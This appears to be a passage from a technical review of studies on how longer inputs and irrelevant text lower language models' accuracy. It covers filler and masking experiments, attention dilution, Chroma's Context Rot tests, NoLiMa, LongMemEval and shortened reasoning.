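|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable summation | 100.0 | 83.0 | 96.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 99.1 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama, MMLU | 97.0 | 97.0 | 63.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 100.0 | 89.2 | 57.3 | 9.7 |
| Mistral, variable summation | 100.0 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 95.3 | 84.6 | 70.6 | 36.4 |
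| Mistral, MMLU | 97.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 33.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 81.5 | 91.0 | 34.8 | 0.0 |

Llama's MMLU result is the clearest example. The model recited 970 of 1,000 questions exactly both with and without the essays, yet adding the essays lowered its accuracy by 24.2 percentage points. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so Llama lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. With the essays, Mistral recited the HumanEval problems better than it did without them, but it solved none of them.

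Other results are less clear. On GSM8K, Llama's recitation score fell by 10.1 points and its accuracy by 12.3, so failed retrieval could account for most of the drop in accuracy. On MMLU, Mistral's recitation score fell by more than its accuracy.

The MMLU result also can't come from shortened reasoning, the effect that Rodionov and colleagues measured. The prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, so there was no written reasoning to shorten.

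### What a perfect recitation proves

Recitation shows that a model can access the evidence when told to copy it, but not that the model used the evidence to solve the problem, because it wasn't asked to recite the evidence in the solving runs.

Copying the evidence may also be an easier form of lookup than the task requires. The recitation prompt ends with the heading that precedes the evidence at the top of the input, so the model only has to continue the text word by word. To add up three of 50 variables, it has to pick three entries out of a list of very similar ones. Mistral's scores of 99% for recitation and 2% for summation could therefore still reflect a lookup problem. This objection is weaker for MMLU, where the evidence is the text of a single question.

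### Essays, blank space and hidden tokens

The essays might also have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues tried three other versions. In one, they replaced the essays with blank space. In another, they used masking, which hides the filler from the attention mechanism but leaves the evidence and question as far apart as before. In the last, they put visible blank space in front of the evidence, so that the evidence stood right next to the question. These are the percentage points of accuracy that each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler:

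| Model and task | Essays between | Blanks between | Masked tokens between | Blanks in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable summation | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, variable summation | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
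| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Accuracy fell in all 32 cases. It usually fell most with the essays, so their content probably caused some of the drop. But Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by about 20 points even when the added input was only blank space.

Individual numbers are not very reliable, because the researchers ran each experiment only once. With masking, Llama's score on variable summation fell by 24 points at 15,000 tokens, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000. Mistral's GSM8K score without filler ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across the paper's tables.

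The masking results are also odd. On GSM8K and HumanEval, Llama did worse with masked filler than with visible essays. If masking only removed the distraction, Llama should have done better.

### How attention spreads over more tokens

Masking matters because it rules out one explanation for the harm. A transformer turns relevance scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of them all. Suppose an input has n tokens, and the score of the one the model needs (the target) is higher than every other token's by the same lead, d. The target's weight is then:

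weight = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × e^−d)

If the target token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, each other token gets only about 0.000045 times the target's weight. In an input of 4,000 tokens, the others together get 0.18 times the target's weight, so the target's weight is 0.85. At 128,000 tokens, they get 5.8 times the target's weight, which falls to 0.15. This happens even if none of the added tokens resembles the target.

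To keep half of the attention, the target's attention score must exceed the other tokens' scores by about ln n, where n is the input length in tokens. This lead is 8.3 at 4,000 tokens and 11.8 at 128,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the length. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the formula as a lower bound on the target's weight and finds that the predicted pattern explains 91% to 94% of the variation in measured attention.

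Developers can counter this spreading of attention by making attention scores grow with input length. One method in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) multiplies all scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. If the target's score led the others by 10 at 4,000 tokens, the lead would grow to about 14.2 at 128,000 tokens, where the target would have a weight of about 0.92.

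The formula also shows why distractors can matter much more than length. A token that scores only 1 point below the target gets 0.37 times as much attention, so 16 such tokens would together get about as much attention as 128,000 irrelevant ones.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by having five small open models find a four-digit code in a longer text. (This is not the Liu of *Lost in the Middle*.) In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the share of attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much less likely the right answer became, while length explained at most 8%.

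A model can still answer correctly when the evidence gets a smaller share of its attention. One of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did almost as well as in short inputs until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35. Below that, its performance dropped steeply. The formula describes a single attention calculation, whereas a model makes many in each layer.

Masked tokens get no attention, so they drop out of the sum and the target's weight is the same as in the short input. The losses with masking must therefore have another cause.

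### Distances that are rare in training

Masking does not change the distance between the evidence and the question. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that models handle long distances badly because such distances are rare in training. A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighboring tokens but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. Many training texts are also short. In a common training dataset cut into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,536 tokens or more made up less than 5% of the total.

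To test the idea, An and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, one with a 2K window and one with a 4K window. They measured the longest input in which each could find at least two of four needles. The 2K model needed about 1 trillion tokens of training to reach 1,400 tokens, while the 4K model needed 400 billion. But when each model first managed an input of 1,280 tokens, it had encountered that distance about 100 billion times.

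The researchers then changed how existing models number distant tokens. Their method, STRING, replaces the longest distances with shorter ones that the model has learned better, and needs no further training. At 128K tokens, it raised the RULER score of Llama 3.1 70B from 66.6% to 81.7% and that of Qwen2 72B from 53.7% to 84.6%. Because the input text stayed the same, this is strong evidence that poorly learned distances had been lowering these models' scores.

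Du and colleagues think the same bias explains their results, but it seems to explain them only partly. In An and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B's lookup got much worse only at distances above about 90,000 tokens, three times the longest in Du and colleagues' experiment. Yet in that experiment, Llama lost 11.3 points on MMLU with only 3,750 masked tokens, more than half of what it lost with 30,000. The bias fits Mistral's results better, since 30,000 tokens nearly fill its context window.

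Some of the same researchers later blamed the way the models encode position. *RoPE distinguishes neither positions nor tokens in long contexts provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) examines rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position. Developers often adjust the rotation speeds for long inputs. According to the paper, this adjustment helps a model distinguish tokens but makes it worse at distinguishing positions.

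### Whether length alone is to blame

Du and colleagues conclude that "the sheer length of the input alone" can hurt performance, but neither of their strictest versions of the experiment isolates length. In one, masking hides the filler, but the evidence is still 30,000 positions away from the question. The other puts the evidence next to the question but leaves 30,000 blanks visible to the model.

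A further test could place masked filler in front of the evidence, which would avoid both the visible blanks and the gap between the evidence and the question. RoPE makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. Attention between the evidence and the question would therefore work as it does in the short input, and only their distance from any unmasked tokens at the very start would be greater. If accuracy recovered, the harm in the other versions would have come from the visible blanks or the gap.

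Liu's experiments suggest that both can independently harm performance. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their scores fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so the original finding holds for more than one pair of models.

Liu then tested how well models found a code when the filler was masked and when the same filler was visible. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time with visible filler, but only 48% to 54% with masked filler. If masking measured the harm caused by length, visible filler should have done at least as much harm. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to the long empty gaps that masking creates, which a model never encounters in training.

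Blank space turned out not to be neutral either. These are Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU scores with inputs of 4,096 tokens, compared with its score without filler:

| Filler | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5 |
| Masked text | 53.9 |
| Visible blank space | 36.0 |

Du and colleagues chose blanks because they seemed least likely to distract, but here they did by far the most harm. In training, models process thousands of blanks in a row less often than they process a page of ordinary text. The number of blanks matters too, since they had no such effect at 2,048 tokens.

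These results weaken but don't refute the claim that length alone harms performance. Liu's lookup tests used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the MMLU test with visible neutral text stopped at 4,096 tokens. Liu acknowledges that ordinary text could still harm reasoning at 30,000 tokens even if it doesn't harm lookup.

### Smaller drops in closed models

Du and colleagues also tested three larger commercial models, with blank space between the evidence and the question. The first number in each row is the score without filler, and the others are changes in percentage points:

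| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, variable summation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 87.8 | −7.0 | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 82.4 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude, variable summation | 90.2 | −0.6 | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Claude, GSM8K | 95.3 | −3.8 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
| Claude, MMLU | 82.2 | −41.7 | −38.8 | −67.6 |
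| Claude, HumanEval | 90.2 | −0.6 | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0, variable summation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0, GSM8K | 83.2 | +7.7 | +8.6 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 2.0, MMLU | 81.9 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0, HumanEval | 86.0 | −11.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

Apart from Claude on MMLU, no model lost more than 7 points at 30,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini still got every variable sum right, and Gemini did better on GSM8K with the blanks than without them. GPT-4o lost as many points on GSM8K at 7,500 tokens as at 30,000, so adding blanks seems to have mattered more than how many were added.

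Claude's MMLU score fell 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often gave something other than a valid option, since a model that had only become worse at the questions should not score so low. Du and colleagues mention that closed models sometimes refused to recite the evidence in long inputs, so refusals may have affected this test too.

Claude's rows for variable summation and HumanEval are identical, which is almost certainly a copying error. The numbers probably belong to HumanEval, because 148 correct answers out of its 164 problems make 90.2%. The model is also listed as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the paper's text but Claude 3.5 in its table.

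Because of the refusals, the researchers didn't run the recitation check on closed models. Their table therefore doesn't show that these models lost accuracy despite perfect lookup.

The paper's abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across all five models, and both figures are percentage points. The higher figure is Llama's loss on variable summation with 30,000 tokens of essays. The lower figure matches only Mistral's loss on MMLU with 7,500 tokens, but several losses were smaller, including Llama's 12.3 points on GSM8K with 30,000 tokens. Neither figure comes from a closed model, so the range is a poor guide to what a user of GPT-4o or Gemini could have expected, even in 2025.

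### Reciting the evidence into a fresh prompt

If a model can copy the evidence from a long input but can't use it there, a user can have it do the two steps separately. In Du and colleagues' method, the model first copies out everything relevant from the long input, then gets a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question.

On GSM8K with essays as filler, this restored most of Mistral's lost accuracy:

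| Filler tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Recite, then answer | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

Mistral gained 31.2 points at 26,250 tokens, but it also gained 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove. Part of the benefit must come from something other than shortening the input, perhaps from going over the problem twice. If that part is the same at every length, shortening the input accounts for about 25.6 of the 31.2 points.

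It is also unclear whether the fresh prompt is necessary. A model might do just as well if it recited the evidence and then answered within the same long input, since the recited text would be close to the answer. Du and colleagues prompted the models to do this in the recitation check, but they report only how well the models recited, not how many problems they solved.

GPT-4o gained much less on RULER's two question-answering tasks. These are its scores on QA2, the one that requires combining information from more than one paragraph:

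| Input length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 63.2 |
| Recite, then answer | 73.2 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 65.4 |

Reciting first raised GPT-4o's scores at every length, with the largest gain, 4 points, at 32K. But it hardly reduced the decline as inputs grew. Between 4K and 128K, GPT-4o lost 8.0 points when it answered directly and 7.8 when it recited first. On the task that needs only one paragraph, reciting first added 1.8 points at 4K and nothing at 128K. One likely reason is that the model has to choose the right paragraphs before it can copy them. If it leaves one out, the second prompt lacks a fact that the original input contained.

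Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate lookup, and they didn't report RULER results for the open models because failed lookups lowered their scores. The model must also process the full input once, so the method takes more compute than a direct answer. It makes the most sense when the evidence is easy to identify and the reasoning is hard.

### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have repeated Du and colleagues' recitation test on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026), which tested three Claude models and GPT-5.5 by removing irrelevant text instead of adding it.

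One of the benchmarks, BABILong, hides statements about people moving around a house and carrying things in text from books. Arjmandi kept every such statement and cut the book text until the input was about a quarter of its original length. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over inputs that were originally up to 32K tokens long:

| Model | Full input | Irrelevant text cut |
|---|---|---|
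| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |

Only the two weaker models improved by more than chance could explain. A quarter of the problems had no book text to cut, so the gains on the rest were probably larger than these averages. The Claude models could write at most 256 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 for GPT-5.5, and the lower limit may have kept their scores low.

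When Arjmandi instead cut the same amount of text from the middle of the input, regardless of what that text contained, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92.1% to 30.8%. In most cases, the cut removed facts needed for the answer.

A shorter input isn't always better, even when it keeps all the evidence. On 50 long Graphwalks problems, cutting irrelevant text made no significant difference for any of the four models. On OpenAI-MRCR, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower after Arjmandi removed only conversation turns unrelated to the requested text.

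Arjmandi's test can't separate length from distraction, because the removed book text may have been distracting. Two other 2026 studies added filler while keeping the amount of work the same. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, models had to process many items in one input. Padding each item with sentences like "The grass is green" more than doubled the length but left success rates about the same. Models did worse when there were more items to process.

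*CURATOR* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing passages that support an answer. It measures the chance that a model rates a supporting passage above an unsupporting one, which would be 50% with guessing. That chance fell from 80.0% with 8 candidate passages to 65.2% with 128. It was 69.0% with 14,000 irrelevant tokens added to the 128 passages. The test had only 15 questions, so this small rise means little, but there was no sign of the large losses that Llama and Mistral had shown with similar amounts of filler.

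## Chroma's tests of simple tasks at growing length

Most of the experiments described so far asked models to reason, calculate or sort through many similar items. In July 2025, Chroma tested whether longer inputs also hurt performance on very simple tasks, such as finding one sentence or copying a row of words. It ran 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, though not every model in every experiment, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew.

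Chroma sells a database for document retrieval, so it benefits if developers believe that models need carefully selected text. Two of the three researchers, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber, are Chroma cofounders. The company has published its code, needles and cleaned data, so anyone can rerun the tests.

The study's title, *Context Rot*, made that phrase popular. Willison (2025) had quoted it from a Hacker News user, Workaccount2, a month before the study came out, although hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), notes on a talk by the study's first author, Kelly Hong, credits Hong with inventing it. Workaccount2 meant the drop in quality when a long session fills up with distractions and dead ends, and said it began at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5. Chroma uses the term for any loss of reliability as the input grows, but the term doesn't explain why the loss happens.

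### NoLiMa and literal matching

Chroma's first experiment builds on *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from earlier that year. *NoLiMa* makes the needle test harder by removing the words that the question and the needle share. In Kamradt's test, those words let a model find the needle by simple matching. On a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, the ordinary needle test scores about 0.9 and *NoLiMa* about 0.07.

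In one NoLiMa example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. Connecting the two requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. Some questions add another step, for instance by naming a region instead of a city. The benchmark has 58 pairs of questions and needles. The researchers put each needle at 26 depths in five haystacks of shuffled book excerpts, for 7,540 tests per input length.

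They tested 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128K tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of them:

| Model | Short inputs (up to 1K) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |

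At 32K, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half as high as they had on short inputs. Written-out reasoning didn't prevent the drop. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 99.9% on short inputs to 31.1% at 32K.

Unlike RULER, NoLiMa sets the threshold for effective length at 85% of the model's own score on short inputs, so a model that scores poorly at every length doesn't get a low effective length for that reason alone. By this standard, GPT-4o's effective length was 8K tokens.

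Two further tests support the idea that word matching explains the difference. When Modarressi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B questions that repeated the needle's own words, its accuracy at 32K stayed close to its level on short inputs. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence containing a key word from the question, Llama and GPT-4o did much worse.

The attention formula from the previous section suggests why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shared words put the needle's attention score 12 above every other token's, while a mere association puts it 8 above. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the needle would get 99% of the attention with shared words and 75% with the association. At 32,000 tokens, those shares would fall to 84% and 9%. A needle that is easy to find in a short text can therefore become hard to find in a long one.

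Chroma objects that 42 of NoLiMa's 58 pairs (72.4%) require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests knowledge as well as search. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the decline, because GPT-4o showed almost all the necessary knowledge when the input was short. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa by requiring models to cite the needle along with the answer, which shows whether they relied on the right sentence.

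Longer inputs can lower a model's score much more on NoLiMa than on RULER. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small Alibaba models on both. As inputs grew from 4K to 32K tokens, Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2% to 75.4% on RULER's question-answering task with one relevant paragraph, and from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on the same RULER task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa.

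### Needles that resemble the question less

Chroma wanted to vary how closely the needle resembled the question, without requiring outside knowledge. It used two haystacks, Paul Graham's essays and a collection of research papers, and wrote one question and eight needles for each. The question for the essays was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Before adding the needles, the researchers searched the haystacks to make sure they didn't already contain an answer.

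To measure resemblance, they used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Averaged over five embedding models, the needles' similarity to their question ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers. Chroma tested each needle at eight input lengths and 11 positions.

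On short inputs, most models did well even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster with these than with more similar ones. Chroma shows the declines in charts and gives few exact figures. Unlike Liu and colleagues, it found that the needle's position had no notable effect.

Chroma concludes that input length is the main cause of the drop in performance, since the question and needle stayed the same and only irrelevant text was added. But the researchers chose needles on topics that were common in the haystack, such as writing advice. A longer haystack therefore contained more passages on the same topic, which might distract the model from the needle. The experiment shows that the added text hurt performance, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction.

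One result in the study's appendix suggests that distraction contributes to the drop in performance on longer inputs. When Chroma hid the needles about research papers in Graham's essays, where they were off topic, the best models did about equally well at all lengths.

### One distractor or four

For the next experiment, Chroma took a needle that closely matched its question and was therefore easy to find. In it, the classmate's best writing tip is to write every week. The researchers then wrote four distractors, each wrong in one respect:

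1. The advice came from a professor.
2. It was the worst advice.
3. The classmate was from high school.
4. The writer no longer thinks it was the best advice.

They compared inputs with no distractor, with one and with all four, placed at random.

A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. With the same number of distractors, the harm grew as the input got longer. Dilution of attention alone wouldn't cause this, because extra irrelevant text reduces the attention weights of the needle and the distractor in the same proportion. Perhaps telling them apart takes several steps of attention, and each becomes less reliable in a long input, but Chroma did not test this.

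Some distractors also misled models more than others. When the needle about writing advice was hidden in research papers, the second and third distractors appeared most often in wrong answers. So the number of distractors in a document is a poor predictor of how badly they will mislead a model.

The models failed in different ways. Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers with no basis in the needle, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer. GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often with confidence. A plain accuracy score counts declining to answer and giving a wrong answer as the same failure. Suppose two models each get 60% of the questions right, but one declines to answer the rest and the other makes up answers. Only users of the first model would know when to look again.

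### The text around the needle

Chroma next tested whether the needle's similarity to the surrounding text affects performance. In Graham's essays, models did much better with needles about research papers than with needles about writing. In the research papers, the choice of needle made little difference. By Chroma's measure, the two sets of needles differed more in their similarity to the papers (0.654 against 0.394) than to the essays (0.529 against 0.368), so similarity alone can't explain the results. Chroma says that two topics are too few for a general conclusion.

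The researchers also shuffled the sentences of each haystack. They expected the needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument, but models did better with the shuffled text, and Chroma doesn't know why. In the talk, Hong presented the improvement as slight, according to hamel.dev.

Length can't explain this difference, because both versions contain the same sentences. If models find coherent text harder to search, tests with jumbled haystacks, such as NoLiMa, may slightly understate how hard it is to search long real documents.

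### Full chat histories and only the relevant parts

The most direct test of whether shortening an input helps used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Its standard version has 500 questions. *MoM* (2026) reports that each question comes with an average of 47.7 conversations, of which only 1.9 contain evidence for the answer.

Chroma used three kinds of question: those asking for a fact that has changed since the user first mentioned it, those that require working out dates, and those that require combining information from several conversations. After removing 38 questions that were ambiguous or had no answer, Chroma used the remaining 306 in the matched comparison described earlier, between full histories of about 113,000 tokens and about 300 tokens of relevant text.

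All the models did better with the short version. Letting them reason before answering improved their results on both versions but didn't close the gap. Models generally did worst on questions about dates when they answered without reasoning, but when they reasoned first, they did worst on questions that combine several conversations.

The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer more often when given the full history. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did and the correct answer was six days. The model failed to find or use the evidence, but the user at least knows that it hasn't answered the question. Since Chroma had removed the questions without an answer, declining always counted as an error.

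The gap is an upper bound on what a user could gain by selecting text. The short versions were based on the benchmark's labels, which mark the parts that contain the answer, and Chroma then adjusted the selection by hand. A real user or search program doesn't have these labels and may leave out something essential. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026) likewise calls its own test with hand-labeled evidence an upper bound on any improvement from better retrieval.

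Chroma's selection was also unusually narrow. If a history of 113,000 tokens contains about 48 conversations, they average about 2,400 tokens each, so the two containing the evidence would total nearly 5,000. Chroma's short version had about 300. Even a program that found exactly those two conversations would therefore give the model about 15 times as much text as Chroma did.

Grading is a smaller source of uncertainty. GPT-4.1, one of the tested models, graded the answers here and in the needle tests. Its grades matched human grades in more than 99% of cases. But the researchers had used the same examples to revise the grading instructions until they reached that figure, so agreement on new answers may be somewhat lower.

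### Copying repeated words

In the last experiment, the model had to copy a text that repeats one word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. Chroma used seven such combinations and texts of 25 to 10,000 words, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum.

All the models became less accurate as the text grew. Some kept writing the repeated word until they reached their output limit, while others stopped too early. The models placed the odd word correctly more often when it came near the beginning. Starting at about 500 to 750 words, most of the Gemini models began producing words that weren't in the input.

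A few lines of ordinary code could copy the text perfectly, but the models' failure to do so doesn't isolate the effect of input length, because the output grows with the input. To copy 10,000 words, a model has to write 10,000 words, and each word it writes adds to the text it must process next. It also has to keep its place among thousands of identical words, with nothing to mark how far it has got. The decline may come from long outputs and poor counting, so it is weak evidence about questions with short answers.

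The score is based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the copy into the original, adjusted for length. Suppose the original repeats "apple" about 10,000 times with a single "apples" among them. If a model copies everything correctly except the "s", the copy needs one change in about 60,000 characters and gets a nearly perfect score. Chroma therefore checked the position of the odd word separately.

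Here the researchers excluded refusals from the scores instead of counting them as errors. Claude Opus 4 didn't attempt 2.89% of the tasks, GPT-4.1 2.55% and Qwen3-8B 4.21%. Opus sometimes cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted text, or pointed out the word that differed from the rest and asked whether to correct it. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced nothing for 60.29% of the tasks, so the researchers left it out. In the needle tests, models refused only 69 of 194,480 requests, too few to affect the results.

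No model was best at every task. In the talk, Hong said Claude Sonnet 4 was best at copying and GPT-4.1 was best at finding needles.

### Repeats with newer models

The models Chroma tested are now more than a year old. Other researchers have since repeated parts of its LongMemEval comparison, mostly with open models, and shorter inputs still had an advantage in some cases. The evidence for the leading models of late 2026 is indirect and suggests smaller losses from longer inputs.

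*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Llama, GLM-4 and Mistral families on LongMemEval. The models scored between 19.2% and 38.0% when given the full history, and between 41.6% and 57.6% when given text selected from it by a combination of methods. The selection program had no access to the answer, so this test is closer to real use than Chroma's.

The gains were very uneven, however. GLM-4 improved by 5.8 points and Mistral by 38.4. GLM-4 also did worse with passages chosen only by similarity of meaning than with the full history. Mistral's best result, 66.4%, is hard to believe, because it was given only the most recent part of the history, and the other three models scored 16.0% or less under that condition. If all four received the same text, it is unclear how Mistral could answer two-thirds of the questions from it, so its large gain is weak evidence.

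In *MemStrata* (2026), a newer model, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 95% on the benchmark when given about 24,000 tokens that a program had selected from each history. This result covers only the shortened inputs in Chroma's comparison, so it doesn't show how the model would have done with the full histories. But the selections were some 80 times as long as Chroma's, and most of that text must have been irrelevant. The irrelevant text and any selection mistakes together lowered the score by at most five points.

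The closest evidence on the leading closed models comes from two tests described earlier. GPT-5.5 gained less than two points when Arjmandi cut irrelevant text from its input. GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on OpenAI-MRCR even with eight identical requests. OpenAI-MRCR is a harder test of distractors than Chroma's, so this score suggests that the best models have largely overcome their weakness to distractors. Neither test requires finding an answer that shares no words with the question, as NoLiMa does, so these results don't show whether the best models also do well at that kind of search.

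When the whole history is short, selecting parts of it may not improve accuracy. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), the full history was only about 2,800 to 5,200 tokens long. At first, a model that received all of it did as well as or better than the best system that selected parts. After nine simulated weeks, which one did better depended on which model graded the answers. However, the selecting system used only about half as many tokens per question.

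A user can't simply leave the history out, either. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), the successor to LongMemEval, tests models with questions about records of agents' work on websites. Without those records, the best model answered only 14.1% of the questions correctly.

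## Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

In Chroma's chat-history comparison, models did better when they reasoned before answering, but they still did worse with the full history than with only the relevant parts. This may be because the added text changes how models reason. Rodionov and colleagues found that models often reason much less about a problem when it comes with something unrelated, even just another short problem.

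### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens are the steps a model writes out before its answer. For Lena's rolls, a model might write that 7 × 12 is 84 and that 84 − 15 is 69, then check that 69 + 15 is 84 before answering "69". The check doesn't change the answer here, but it would have revealed a mistake in the subtraction.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cautions that a model's written reasoning may not show all of the computation behind its answer, since a model can rely on a hint it never mentions. The number of reasoning tokens is therefore only a rough measure of how thoroughly a model works on a problem.

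### The same problem in different settings

Rodionov and colleagues gave models the same problems in four settings:

- alone
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data
- together with a second, unrelated problem
- late in a conversation, after unrelated requests and replies

The test problems were olympiad mathematics problems from IMOAnswerBench, graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The five main models were Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking. A model could usually write up to 80,000 reasoning tokens, which was nearly always enough, so the output limit can't explain these results, though it may explain those from PredicateLongBench.

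Models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when a problem came with irrelevant text than when they got the problem alone. On the programming tasks, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 22,837 reasoning tokens when it got a task alone and 6,222, or 73% fewer, when the task came late in a conversation. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%.

These are the results on IMOAnswerBench with and without Shakespeare:

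| Model | Correct, alone (%) | Correct, after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |

In this matched comparison, the whole problem comes right before the model starts writing. The subject of the added text made little difference. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0%, and both wrote slightly less than with Shakespeare.

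With two problems in one prompt, each problem appeared once in first place and once in second:

| Model | Alone (%) | In first place (%) | In second place (%) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 66.8 | 58.0 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 15.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 9.8 |

The losses are in percentage points. As a share of each model's score on the problems alone, they range from 13% to 19%.

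Adding a second olympiad problem lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score more than adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did, and the two additions lowered gpt-oss-120b's score equally. Two problems make a very short input, so length can't explain the drop from the second problem. Some of the apparent harm from long inputs may therefore come from having anything else alongside the problem. However, two problems also require more work than one, so this comparison isn't matched.

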